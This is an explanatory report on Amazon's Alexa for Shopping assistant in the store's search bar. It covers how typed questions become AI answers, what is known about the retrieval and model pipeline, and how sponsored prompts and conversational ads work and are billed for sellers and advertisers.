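# AI-generated answers in Amazon's search bar: how Alexa for Shopping works and what it changes for shoppers, advertisers and sellers

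## What Amazon changed in its search bar in May 2026

Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, an AI shopping assistant, in the United States on May 13, 2026. It compares products, writes buying guides, tracks prices and can place orders, much of which Amazon's earlier chatbot, Rufus, already did. The main change is that shoppers can now use the assistant through the store's main search bar. A customer who types a question there may get an AI-generated answer, often with suggested products. Previously, the same question would have returned only a list of products.

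### The results page before the change

Traditionally, a shopper on Amazon types a keyword such as "coffee grinder", and the store returns pages of coffee grinders in ranked order, each with a photograph, a price and a star rating. The shopper is left to open a few of the product pages, read reviews and work out why one grinder costs four times as much as another.

Some of those grinders are organic listings, which Amazon's search system ranked without anyone paying for the place. Others are sponsored listings, for which an advertiser bid for the place and pays Amazon each time a shopper clicks. Both kinds appear in the same results and look much alike apart from a small label. Many of the products come from third-party sellers, independent businesses that sell through Amazon's store. The order matters a great deal to them, because a shopper who finds a decent grinder near the top has little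 reason to scroll on. A seller whose grinder ranks low can try to improve its organic rank, buy a sponsored place, or both.

The new answers come from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions written in ordinary words. A model writes each answer piece by piece, predicting at each step what text should come next. This lets it respond to a question nobody has typed before, but it can also produce fluent sentences that are wrong.

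### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon first offered shoppers such a model in February 2024, when it released a test version of Rufus to a limited group. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, Amazon trained Rufus on its product catalog, customer reviews, the questions and answers that customers post on product pages, and material from the web. All US customers got access on July 12, 2024, just before Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. In November 2025 Amazon added a memory for account details, price tracking and automatic buying. By Amazon's count, 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025.

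Alexa+, which came from a different part of the company, is Amazon's general voice and text assistant, rebuilt around large language models. It runs on Echo speakers and other devices. Amazon began rolling it out in February 2025 after a long development that discarded most of the old Alexa software, according to Bloomberg's launch-day story, republished by TTNews as *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*. Alexa+ costs $20 a month and is free for members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership program.

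The May merger combined Rufus's product knowledge and the customer's shopping history with what the customer had told Alexa+ at home. Information now flows both ways, so a conversation with a kitchen speaker can affect a product recommendation in the app the next day. In an example from Amazon's launch announcement, a customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the search bar. Alexa for Shopping knows the make from an earlier conversation about detergent, so it can explain that the code signals a drying problem and suggest some fixes. The customer solves the problem by resetting the machine and doesn't buy anything.

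That is a marketing department's story, not evidence of how well the assistant performs. Still, it is odd in an announcement about a shop's search box, and it gives a fair idea of how much more Amazon wants the box to do. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* pointed out on launch day that the arrangement also depends on Amazon keeping a long record of what people say and buy. Customers can review their interactions in a privacy dashboard or ask the assistant what information it holds about them.

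### Who gets the answers, and what "by default" means

The assistant is free to any US customer signed in to an Amazon account and doesn't require a Prime membership or an Echo device. Amazon planned to make it available to all these customers within about a week of the launch.

Bloomberg reported that the new search experience would appear "by default". Previously, shoppers had to notice a blue and orange icon and tap it to open Rufus. Now they type in the usual search bar, and Amazon's software decides whether to show an AI answer or the usual product listings, a step known as query routing. Daniel Rausch, an Amazon vice president who leads teams working on Alexa, told Bloomberg that the choice depends on how the shopper structures the search. A request to compare espresso machines or put together a skin-care routine gets an AI answer, while "pants" or "bananas" leads straight to product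 listings.

"By default" means that nobody has to opt in to AI answers, though not every search produces one. People who tapped the Rufus icon had chosen to talk to a chatbot, and they may well have been keener, or closer to buying something, than the average visitor. Many of the people who see an AI answer in the search bar never went looking for one, so the effects found among Rufus users may not apply to them.

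Shoppers can also see generated text without asking a question. Amazon places AI overviews at the top of some search results and on individual product pages. The overviews in search results briefly summarize a product category and what to look for in it, and those on product pages are similar. At launch, the overviews were already available to millions of customers, and Amazon was extending them to all US shoppers.

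The search bar changes apply to Amazon's Shopping app, but it is less clear how many of them shoppers see on a desktop computer. Bloomberg described the new search bar as a feature of both Amazon's website and its mobile app. Amazon's announcement describes the assistant as available in both, but it describes questions in the main search bar and overviews above the results as features of the Shopping app. Amazon's feature page, updated on October 29, keeps that wording.

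Several other functions arrived or expanded at the same time. Shoppers can select several products in the search results and have the assistant compare them side by side, or ask for a custom buying guide before a large purchase such as a television. Product pages display up to a year of price history. Shoppers can also set a Scheduled Action, which is a standing instruction such as to add a certain sunscreen to the cart if its price drops to $10 and they have not bought any in the last two months.

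Shop Direct may be the most important of these extras for third-party sellers. It lets the assistant show products from other stores on the web, so a seller's product can appear next to one from a business that does not sell on Amazon. For some of these outside products, Amazon will complete the purchase for the customer through a function called Buy for Me. Amazon opened Shop Direct to outside product feeds in March 2026, when PPC Land reported that it included more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants.

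### Amazon's reasons

Rausch told Bloomberg that customers have many places to shop and will reward a store that makes shopping easier: "If you make something that easy and you help, you will benefit from it." He described the search-bar decision as a matter of "faith" in that idea and gave no figures.

Bloomberg gave a more defensive reason. Shoppers had begun asking general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini what to buy, and both companies had been making it easier to go from an answer to a purchase. Some chatbot makers had signed up retailers as partners. Google's ordinary web search had also been showing AI-written answers for several years. A shopper who chooses a coffee grinder in ChatGPT may never see Amazon's results page or the advertisements on it. The trade publication Mass Market Retailers added that Amazon wants to keep data on what people view and then buy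 within its own platforms. These defensive motives are compatible with the earlier one, which a company would obviously prefer to discuss.

By the autumn, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was speaking more openly about competition from shopping agents, programs that browse a store and buy things on a person's instructions. On the third-quarter earnings call on October 29, he told analysts that few customers shop through outside agents yet because the experience is "still not great", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. He expects Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent for buying from Amazon.

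Amazon has not left that outcome entirely to customers. It is suing the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon for its users, although the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted an injunction against Comet in August 2026 and refused in September to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. It had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, the evening before, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the product, as Constantin (2026) described in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. One of Amazon's objections was that such agents bypass the personalization on its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their history. Jassy remarked on the poor experience of outside agents, but Amazon's own policy is one reason they are inconvenient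 to use there.

### The rollout up to December 2026

Amazon spent the following months adding tasks and countries. The largest batch came on October 29, with more than 100 everyday actions for US customers in the app and online. *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* (Walk-Morris, 2026) lists gift registries, subscriptions, delivery instructions and billing questions among them. A customer can now tell the assistant to skip the next delivery of dog food or ask about the status of a refund. Amazon's page also describes "Update Me When", which watches Amazon and the wider web and sends a notice when, for example, a favorite author publishes a new book.

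Most of this is account management. It gives people more reasons to open the assistant and will raise any count of interactions, but it has little effect on which coffee grinder a shopper sees. Amazon described the search-bar feature itself in almost the same words in October as in May.

On November 6 Amazon began letting invited customers in the United States order through Alexa for Shopping by text message. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), an invited customer accepts the terms, links a phone number and then texts a contact called "Alexa Shopping". Customers can add items to a cart by text, and sending a photograph can help the assistant find similar items. Amazon planned to extend access to millions more people within weeks. A text conversation has no results page, so the assistant's suggestions face less competition for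 the shopper's attention than they would in the app.

The assistant has been slower to reach countries outside the United States. In September, Amazon began a beta in the United Arab Emirates for selected customers, who open the assistant from an icon, much as Americans once opened Rufus. Amazon's description of that version mentions research, gift ideas and comparisons but not the main search bar. Canada got the fuller product on November 12, as Blake (2026) reported in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*. Canadians can ask questions in the search bar, see AI overviews and check a year of prices, again free and without Prime. Target-price alerts were to follow. The rollout was due to take about a week, just ahead of the Black Friday sales that began on November 19.

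### What kinds of evidence exist

The direct way to measure the new search bar's effects would be for Amazon to turn off the AI answers for a random group of shoppers, leave them on for everyone else, and compare what the two groups saw, clicked and bought. Little of the available evidence comes close to such an experiment.

Amazon's announcements and earnings statements are the best source on what the feature is, but the company chooses which numbers to release. It also now applies the name Alexa for Shopping retroactively to the assistant it launched as Rufus in February 2024. In October 2026, Amazon reported that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months. More than half of that period came before the May launch, and the total includes people who used the assistant without ever typing a question into the main search bar.

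Other evidence comes from outside Amazon's publicity, and each kind has limits. Court filings can reveal internal documents about advertising that Amazon would not otherwise publish, though litigation tends to run years behind the product. Browsing and sales records show what people who used the assistant did, but not whether the assistant caused it. Randomized experiments in online stores can establish cause, but only for the store and feature tested. In controlled tests, researchers give shopping assistants the same task many times and change one detail, such as a product's position or description. These tests show how an assistant chooses products, and less about whether people follow its advice. Economic models predict how prices and advertising would change under stated assumptions. Third-party sellers see their own traffic and advertising bills week by week but have to guess why they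 change.

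## How a typed question becomes an AI answer

Amazon has not published a technical description of Alexa for Shopping. Its product and help pages describe what the assistant does, and in 2024 and 2025 its engineers wrote about how Rufus works. The Rufus material is still relevant because Amazon says Rufus will keep powering parts of the new assistant, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping*. Amazon did not specify which parts, so applying the Rufus material to Alexa for Shopping takes some guesswork.

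| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Software decides whether a query gets an AI answer or a product list | Amazon documents the step but not the rule |
| Planning | A small model works out what information to fetch | Amazon documents it only for Rufus |
| Retrieval | Software fetches product data, reviews and web pages | Amazon documents the kinds of source, and the method only for Rufus |
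| Personalization | Orders, browsing and Alexa conversations shape the answer | Amazon documents the step, and the mechanism only for Rufus |
| Writing | One of several language models generates the text | Amazon names the models only for Rufus |
| Choice of products | A few products appear in or beside the text | Mostly inference |

### Deciding whether to answer

According to Amazon's launch post, the main search bar "recognizes when you're asking a question". Neither that description nor Rausch's comment in TTNews about how a search is structured specifies what counts as a question. Checking for question marks or words like "what" would not be enough, because Amazon's examples include "Compare Kindles" and a statement about a dishwasher's error code.

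The May launch made the search bar's role sound newer than it was. Amazon said in February 2024 that customers in the Rufus beta could type a question into the app's search bar to open a chat box at the bottom of the screen, then swipe it away to return to the usual results.

*Exploring Query Understanding for Amazon Product Search*, by Amazon search engineers Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), describes software that does this kind of sorting. It first labels the parts of a query. In "red shoes", for instance, "red" is a color and "shoes" is a product type. The search engine then looks for products with matching attributes. This was enough for most searches, because more than 90% were combinations of attributes rather than questions in ordinary language, and over 80% had fewer than six words.

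If people still search that way, most of their searches give the assistant little to answer. Amazon would like the habit to change. Rajiv Mehta, its vice president of conversational shopping, said on a company podcast that customers "know what to type and they know what not to type". Amazon reported in August 2026 that he expects more of them to type whatever they want.

In the 2024 system, a language model sorted questions into four groups: product searches, requests for help with orders or Amazon's policies, general knowledge, and sensitive questions, such as harmful or offensive ones. The system searched the catalog only for the first group, so it did not have to answer "Where is my order?" with a page of products.

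The same model rewrote product questions as keywords, because the ordinary search engine handled full sentences badly. When Luo and colleagues gave the search engine questions as customers had typed them, about 24% of the top 16 products were irrelevant and 55% of searches returned sparse results. Rewriting the questions cut those figures to about 6% and under 1%. Follow-up questions, which often refer to something earlier in the conversation, remained difficult. Rewriting them cut the share of irrelevant top products from 50% to 24%.

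It is not known whether Alexa for Shopping still uses this system. If it does, the search engine searches the product index with keywords that a model wrote, not with the shopper's question. Neither shoppers nor sellers whose products are missing from the results would see those keywords.

### Working out what to look up

A language model cannot answer many shopping questions from its training alone, because prices and stock change by the hour and its training data stops at some date. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them.

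In *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, Dubey described a "query planner" in Rufus, a model that classifies each query and helps decide which documents to fetch. A separate, larger model writes the response.

*REAPER* (Joshi, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a planner, built at Amazon for a conversational shopping assistant. It uses a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The planner reads the shopper's question, plus the product's title if the shopper is on a product page, and writes a short list of instructions for other software to carry out.

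A request for nut-free chocolate coins needs one instruction, a product search. "What time will my sheet pan arrive tomorrow?" needs two, one to work out tomorrow's date and another to look up shipments of a sheet pan on that date. A single word can change which instructions are needed. The system can use general information to answer a question about how much memory "a Galaxy phone" has, but for "my Galaxy phone" it must first find out which model the customer bought.

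The researchers used a small model mainly to save time. A large model that alternates between reasoning and fetching information can add several seconds to the wait, whereas their planner writes the whole plan at once. The planner chose the right sequence of tools 95% of the time and gave them the right inputs 92% of the time.

Those figures describe only the plans. The researchers did not test the quality of the final answers, but they note that a planning mistake can carry through to the response. This planner's job closely matches that of the planner in Rufus, but we can only infer that Amazon's shoppers have used this particular design.

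### Where the information comes from

For each answer, Rufus searched much the same store material Amazon had trained it on, according to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon's GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*. It could also query the store's internal systems. By late 2025 it also drew on outside publishers, including *The New York Times*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*, according to Amazon's page on Rufus. It used a tool called Amazon Nova Web Grounding to find and cite web pages.

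According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the product information given to Rufus included results from Amazon's search engine for the customer's query. If Alexa for Shopping works the same way, the model that writes the recommendation may never receive information about a coffee grinder that ranks poorly in ordinary search.

Amazon says only in broad terms that Alexa for Shopping draws on product knowledge, information from across the web, and what the company knows about the customer. It does not explain how the assistant settles conflicts between these sources, such as when a magazine praises a blender that reviewers on Amazon say leaks.

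### How the shopper's history enters the answer

Rufus could receive personal information in two ways, according to a November 2025 post by Amazon's engineers. When the system could determine in advance that a question was about past orders, it included the customer's order history in the first request to the model. In other cases, the model could call a tool to fetch more information as needed. Including the history from the start saved time and made the outcome more predictable.

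Rufus also had an account memory, which could change how it described a product or which products it selected. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer has mentioned owning a golden retriever that sheds, so when they ask about a Roomba robot vacuum, the assistant emphasizes how the vacuum handles pet hair. In another, a shopper who prefers organic produce sees organic tomatoes first when buying ingredients for pasta.

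Alexa for Shopping also uses conversations from Echo devices, the Alexa app, Fire TV and other places. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* help page says the assistant keeps context for whichever profile is logged in. It also advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they do not want Amazon to use it. Customers can correct what the assistant remembers, but few are likely to check whether an old remark, such as one about a small kitchen, still affects its recommendations.

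Personalization makes the answers hard to study from outside Amazon, because two people can type the same words and see different products or different reasons for buying them. A seller who types a question into a personal account may not see what customers see.

### The models and the finished text

Amazon originally built its own language model for Rufus. Its engineers said that most of the ready-made models they tried did poorly on Amazon's shopping tests, and that others were larger, slower and more expensive.

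Training a new version could take weeks or months, and outside models were improving quickly, so Amazon began using several models through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models from different developers. It has named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Nova and the custom shopping model. A "real-time router" chose between them based on the type of query. This router is separate from the query routing in the search bar.

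The engineers said a small, fast model could handle "what is the wattage on this drill?", while planning a camping trip called for more reasoning, a longer conversation and perhaps a web search. They did not say which named model did which job. Tuohy (2026), in *Alexa is moving into Amazon.com*, reported that Rausch referred only to "a series of models" for Alexa for Shopping. It is reasonable to guess that the Rufus models carried over in May, but Amazon could have replaced any of them since.

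In Rufus, the language model produced text and layout instructions, and other software filled in current data from Amazon's systems, a step Amazon Science calls hydration. A price from a database is less likely to be wrong than one the model predicts, but this safeguard doesn't cover claims the model writes itself, such as that a blender is quiet.

### Speed and quality control

Shoppers are used to instant results and will not wait long for a paragraph, so Rufus sent its answer to the screen piece by piece. People could read the beginning while the model was still generating the rest. Amazon also switched its chips to continuous batching, a way of handling groups of requests that let the system start a new request as soon as any one in the group finished, without waiting for the longest answer.

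Amazon also had to speed up the planner, since retrieval depends on its output. For Prime Day, it used parallel decoding, in which a model drafts several pieces of text at once instead of one at a time. Dubey reported that responses became twice as fast and the cost of running the model fell by half. Amazon later saved more time by reusing parts of earlier computations and calling several tools at once.

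Amazon has published less about whether the answers are right. Its engineers had one language model grade another's answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". They also tracked response times, how often customers came back, and how many turns a conversation took. Amazon says that web grounding significantly reduced defects in answers but doesn't give the defect rate before or after.

Some of these measures are ambiguous. A long conversation could mean that a customer found the assistant useful, or that its first answers didn't help. Rufus also learned from customers' likes and dislikes, and Amazon still asks for a thumbs up or down. But customers can judge whether an answer was clear and convenient more easily than whether it left out a better product, which is one reason for the independent accuracy tests discussed later.

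### Six queries compared

For a plain listings search such as "bananas," the search engine only needs to recognize the type of product and rank what is available. No language model has to write anything for the shopper.

Amazon lists "Compare Kindles" among the queries the assistant can answer. The assistant probably looks up the current Kindle models and fetches their specifications, prices and reviews, though Amazon does not describe those steps. Every Kindle is an Amazon product, so the assistant does not have to make the difficult choice of which competitors to include. The query "Compare e-readers" would show more about how it makes that choice.

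**"What's a good skincare routine for men?"** also gets an AI answer. Under the 2024 classification, it could have counted as either general knowledge or a broad search for products. The difference matters commercially because a general explanation might say to cleanse and moisturize, while a shopping answer must pick a cleanser out of thousands. Bloomberg describes shoppers using a prompt to build a routine and order the products, so at least some of these answers lead to specific items.

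To answer "When did I last order AA batteries?", the assistant has to find one fact in the customer's order history. In Amazon's similar example, asking "where are my AA batteries?" brings up the order and its delivery time instead of a page of battery listings. The customer can check this kind of answer against the order page, which is easier than checking most product advice.

The answer to "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" depends on the assistant remembering the dishwasher's make from the earlier conversation about detergent. Amazon doesn't name the source of the troubleshooting advice. The assistant could also get the make wrong, for example if the customer had been buying detergent for a parent whose dishwasher is a different make.

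**"quiet dishwasher under $700."** It is not known how Amazon routes this query. It combines a product type, a feature and a price limit, like the attribute searches that Luo and colleagues found to be so common. It also resembles "best headphones for travel", an example Rausch gave to Tuohy. That search sorts the results by features useful for travel and also brings up an answer from Alexa, so a keyword query can get both a list and an AI answer.

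Someone could settle the matter by typing the query into many signed-in accounts, along with variants such as "which dishwasher under $700 is quiet?", and recording what appeared. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which used a similar approach to study Google, found that Google generated an AI overview for 86.2% of one set of questions and for 76.5% of the same questions reduced to keywords. It generated one for only 17.4% of a set of Amazon retail queries. Little can be inferred about Amazon's rates from Google's, but the results show that phrasing can affect whether an AI answer appears without determining it, and that the kind of query can have a much larger effect.

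### Four kinds of generated output

| Output | What sets it off | Sources Amazon names | In the Shopping app | On the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A question or request in the search bar or chat window | Amazon's store, the web and the customer's history | Search bar and chat window | Chat window; also the search bar, according to press reports |
| Side-by-side comparison | The shopper selects products in the search results | Features, prices and reviews | Search results | Not specified |
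| Custom shopping guide | A request for help with a large or unfamiliar purchase | Features, prices and reviews from Amazon and the web, plus the shopper's priorities | Chat window | Probably the chat window |
| AI overview | Some searches and product pages; Amazon gives no rule | None specified | Above some results and on product pages | Probably on product pages; no confirmation above results |

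The side-by-side comparison gives shoppers the most control because they tick the products to compare. Marketing researchers call the products a shopper is considering the consideration set. The "Compare with Similar" button on product pages looks much the same, but the assistant picks the alternatives. A typed request to compare espresso machines gives the assistant even more control, because the shopper may not have any particular machine in mind.

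Custom guides and direct answers are harder to separate. In the feature list it updated on October 29, Amazon says that "What should I consider when shopping for a surfboard?" produces a guide, but it lists the similarly worded skincare question as a search-bar question. A guide seems to involve more research and a more structured comparison. Amazon does not say how the assistant chooses between the two, or whether it sometimes gives a short answer before offering a guide.

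Shoppers don't need to ask a question to get an AI overview, and its advice on what to look for could influence them before they look at any products. If they read in an overview of coffee grinders that burr grinders are better than blade grinders, they may find the blade grinders on the page less appealing. Amazon doesn't say what overviews are based on or whether they vary between customers.

Product pages carry other AI-generated text that is easy to confuse with an overview. According to Amazon's guide to its AI features, the "Customers say" summaries are based only on reviews. Another feature, "Why you might like this", uses the shopper's preferences to explain why an item may suit them.

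### What works in the app and on the website

Bloomberg reported that the new search bar works on the website as well as in the app. Engadget's *Amazon made a version of Alexa just for shopping* also said that shoppers could type questions into the website's search bar. Tuohy, who like Bloomberg's reporter had interviewed Rausch, described the assistant as "front and center" in both places.

On its own pages, Amazon describes search-bar questions and overviews above the results only for the app, and directs desktop users to an Alexa icon at the top of the screen. In covering the Canadian launch, Blake mentions the website, the app and the search bar, but doesn't say whether the bar works the same way on the website as in the app.

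Thurrott's *Amazon Introduces New Alexa for Shopping Experience* gives the most plausible account, which puts the assistant in the search bar on both the website and the app but places overviews above the search results only in the app. The assistant certainly works on the website, where its chat window can answer questions. Shoppers can very likely ask questions in the website's search bar too, because reporters agree that they can, though Amazon's written instructions don't confirm it. There is no good evidence that desktop shoppers see overviews above their results.

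Amazon's wording may be careless, or the feature may have reached the app first. Either way, it makes sense to record app and desktop visits separately when measuring the effects of AI answers.

### How products get into an answer

The largest omission from Amazon's pages is how the assistant selects products. Amazon does not explain how the assistant picks three particular moisturizers for a skincare answer, why one comes first, or why it shows three and not six.

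Rufus received product information from Amazon's ordinary search results, so organic rank probably has some influence. Amazon also says that it personalizes its store as a whole using reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and customers' browsing and shopping history. It does not say that the assistant uses all of these factors, or how much weight each one gets. A seller therefore cannot tell whether cutting a price by 5% would help a product more than delivering it a day sooner.

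Amazon also does not say whether it treats its own brands the same as other companies' products in AI answers, or whether the profit on a sale affects those answers. The lack of a published policy is not evidence of favoritism, but it means outsiders have to look for favoritism by testing the assistant.

In *Rufus*, a review of Amazon's official material on the assistant, the search consultancy Dejan lists other details Amazon had not published: how the system chose among its models, how it ranked the documents it retrieved, how its safety controls worked, and the full set of tests Amazon used before making changes. The documents on Alexa for Shopping don't provide these details either. They also omit the share of searches that get an AI answer, which is needed to estimate the feature's effect on sellers.

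A seller's product can drop out at several points. Software may rewrite the question into keywords that don't fit the product's description. The search engine may rank the product too low for the assistant to retrieve it, or the assistant may retrieve it but leave it out of the few it shows. In each case, the seller sees only that the product is missing. Advertising is another way to appear, since existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible to be shown in conversations with the assistant, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026).

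## Advertisements inside the AI answers

A seller's ordinary ad campaign for Amazon's search results may now also run inside conversations with the assistant, even if the seller didn't ask for it. Amazon also uses these campaigns to produce sponsored prompts, which are paid questions that invite shoppers to start a conversation about a product or brand.

### What a shopper can come across

Sponsored listings were the first ads in the assistant. In late 2024 Amazon told advertisers that their ads might appear in Rufus and that the chatbot might write text to go with them, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*. In Alexa for Shopping, these listings appear within the conversation.

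Sponsored prompts come in two types, named after the campaigns that produce them. Sponsored Products campaigns, which advertise individual items, produce prompts with questions about an item. Sponsored Brands campaigns, which promote a brand, produce prompts about the brand or the whole category, according to the advertising software company Adbrew.

Intentwise's *Explained*, a guide from another software company, described how prompts looked during their trial period. A shopper browsing televisions saw a list of suggested questions under "Customers ask". Most were general, such as which features matter for gaming. One, about which Samsung TVs are good for gaming, had a small gray "sponsored" notice. Clicking the sponsored question brought up an answer written by Rufus, followed by an ad with an add-to-cart button.

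At that stage, prompts appeared only on product pages. By March 2026 Amazon was also putting them in shopping results, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Clicking a prompt could open a chat with Rufus or show a reply on the same page.

In *The new creative advantage* (2026), Amazon Ads announced plans to extend prompts beyond Amazon's own store from July. Someone reading another publisher's website might see a display ad with the question "What hair types is this best for?" and tap it to start a conversation with Alexa for Shopping, without having searched on Amazon.

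Amazon also sells ads outside the store's search bar, on its Echo Show screens. Alexa+ answers requests for product recommendations there with a mix of organic and sponsored options, according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025). Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a newer format that lets people do both without leaving the ad.

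### A lamp campaign, from keyword to conversation

Amazon Ads illustrates the appeal of conversational ads with a customer who tells Alexa they need the best lamp for their kid's room. Suppose a seller already advertises a small bedside lamp through Sponsored Products and bids 80 cents a click on the keyword "kids lamp".

The seller chose the product, the keyword and the bid. Amazon Ads' *Targeting options with Sponsored Products* defines keywords as word combinations that advertisers bid on to match what customers type. The seller could also have used negative targeting to keep the ad out of certain searches, such as those for lava lamps.

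Sellers could also choose automatic targeting, in which Amazon matches the ad using product information and past searches. Amazon Ads' *New Sponsored Products targeting options* describes four settings that sellers can turn on or off. Close match and loose match show the ad to people whose searches are closely or loosely related to the lamp. Substitutes shows it to people viewing similar lamps, and complements shows it to people viewing products that go with a lamp, such as a nightstand.

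None of these choices is specific to conversations. Amazon automatically makes the campaign eligible for Alexa for Shopping. When a parent types "What's the best lamp for my kid's room?", Amazon's software, not the seller, determines whether to write an answer, whether to include ads in it, and whether this lamp is relevant enough to advertise there.

The least clear step is how Amazon connects the keyword to the parent's question. In 2024 EMARKETER reported that ads in Rufus would depend on the customer's search terms and the context of the question. If the parent has mentioned a toddler who pulls things off tables, a good salesperson would suggest a lamp that clamps to the wall. Amazon has not explained whether its ad system would consider the toddler or treat the request as another search for "kids lamp". If the assistant still rewrites questions as keywords, as Amazon's 2024 system did,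 it could lose some of that detail before the ad system chooses an ad.

If the lamp is selected, Amazon also decides where it appears in the reply. Under the terms announced for Rufus, Amazon may add its own sentence, such as one recommending the lamp for bedtime reading. If the lamp is too bright for a bedroom, the seller might not learn of the mistake until the customer returns it.

These guides describe campaigns as they worked before the autumn. MediaPost's *Amazon Reboots Ad Business, Emphasizes Agentic* (2026) reports that Amazon announced new core campaign types on September 29 as part of an effort to merge its separate ad tools. A seller starting today may therefore face different initial choices.

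### From free trial to paid clicks

Amazon introduced sponsored prompts on November 11, 2025, as a free open beta. On March 10, 2026, it announced that they would become generally available in the United States on March 25 and that it would start charging for clicks. PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* noted that the announcement focused on what the prompts could do and that some advertisers may have missed the new charge.

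Amazon had automatically enrolled all eligible Sponsored Products and Sponsored Brands campaigns, except those run by authors and publishers. Advertisers who did nothing therefore began paying on March 25 for clicks on prompts, which had previously been free.

Advertisers can't bid separately for prompts. Amazon prices a click on a prompt through the same auction and bid adjustments as the rest of the campaign, so the lamp seller's 80-cent bid also covers questions about the lamp. Those clicks may be worth less to the seller. A shopper who clicks on an ordinary ad goes to the lamp's product page, while one who clicks on "Is this bright enough to read by?" may just want an answer. PPC Land warned that a campaign's return on ad spending could change if the two kinds of click led to purchases at different rates.

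Amazon also intends to charge advertisers by the click for sponsored listings inside conversations. The Keyword described a leaked Amazon presentation, obtained by Adweek, which said ads in Rufus would no longer be free as they became available to more advertisers. Amazon confirmed the presentation was real but gave no specific prices.

Amazon's software writes the prompts using the product page, the campaign's data and the Brand Store, a brand's own set of pages on Amazon. According to PPC Land's *Amazon launches free AI prompts for sponsored ad campaigns*, relying on this material makes false claims less likely than letting a chatbot generate text freely. However, product pages and Brand Stores are largely sales material, so an answer could represent them accurately and still leave out a product's main drawback.

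### What advertisers can read, stop and measure

| | Sponsored listing in a conversation | Sponsored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bid | No | No |
| Author of the text | Amazon may add text to the listing | Amazon |
| When the advertiser can read it | Amazon describes no way to do so | In the ad console, after a shopper has clicked |
| How to turn it off | Amazon describes no separate switch | Pause individual prompts |
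| Separate results | No, according to guides to Rufus | Yes, for each prompt |

The console's Prompts tab lists a prompt only after someone has clicked on it. Because Amazon charges for clicks, advertisers who rely on the tab pay for at least one click on a prompt before they can read it. If thousands of shoppers saw a badly worded question about the lamp but none of them clicked, the seller would not find it in the tab.

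Sources differ on how completely an advertiser can opt out. Amazon Ads' *Conversational marketing* and the March announcement both say that advertisers can pause individual prompts at any time. A copy of the Intentwise guide says they can also turn off sponsored prompts altogether. That option may have existed only during the beta, or Amazon's short descriptions may omit it. Pausing prompts one by one gives a seller with hundreds of products little control, because new prompts can keep appearing.

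For prompts that get clicks, advertisers can see each prompt's wording, the ad it belongs to, how often it was shown and clicked, what the clicks cost, the resulting sales, and the number of orders over seven days. Amazon gives instructions for finding this report under Sponsored Products but not under Sponsored Brands, although the Prompts tab is available for both.

Sponsored listings in conversations are much harder to track. According to an earlier Intentwise guide, advertisers could not direct ads to Rufus or see which of their ads appeared there. Amazon put the results in a placement category called "Other", along with those from ads on outside sites such as Pinterest. Novadata, which also advises Amazon sellers, likewise found no way to filter for Rufus conversations.

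In June 2026 Amazon promoted its ability to track conversational ads from first view to purchase, but it did not describe a separate report for conversations in Alexa for Shopping. Without such a report, the lamp seller may know that the campaign sold 40 lamps but not how many of the buyers saw the ad while talking to the assistant.

### Amazon's performance figures

PPC Land noted in March that Amazon had published no performance data from the beta. In June, Amazon reported that almost a fifth of the people who engage with a prompt keep talking about that brand, and that a Sponsored Brands ad gets 6% more conversions when prompts are added.

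The 20% figure covers only people who interacted with a prompt. Amazon did not say how many people saw one and ignored it. If 10,000 shoppers saw the lamp prompt and 100 clicked, about 20 would continue the conversation, or 0.2% of those who saw it. Some of the other 80 may have been satisfied with the first answer, while others may have lost interest.

An Amazon executive worded this figure more loosely on June 22, saying that nearly 20% continued the conversation "with Alexa for Shopping". A parent who clicked on the lamp prompt and then asked about a competitor's lamp would count under this wording but not necessarily under the earlier one. Under either wording, the figure measures conversation, not sales.

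The 6% increase in conversions is closer to what advertisers care about, but "conversions" could mean the number of purchases or the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose an ad gets 10,000 clicks and 500 orders, a conversion rate of 5%. If prompts increased orders by 6%, to 530, but also brought in 1,000 more clicks, the conversion rate would fall to about 4.8%, and the advertiser would have paid for the extra clicks.

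Some of the 30 additional orders might have happened without the prompt, in which case they are not incremental sales. If 20 of those customers would have bought the same product through its organic listing, the prompt produced only 10 new sales, and the advertiser paid to reach the other 20 unnecessarily.

Which ads Amazon compared also matters. Because enrollment is automatic, there are few obvious comparison groups. Ads without prompts may belong to advertisers who paused the prompts, or to products for which Amazon's software had not generated any, and those ads could perform differently for other reasons. A comparison with the same ads before Amazon added prompts would have to account for seasonal demand and price changes.

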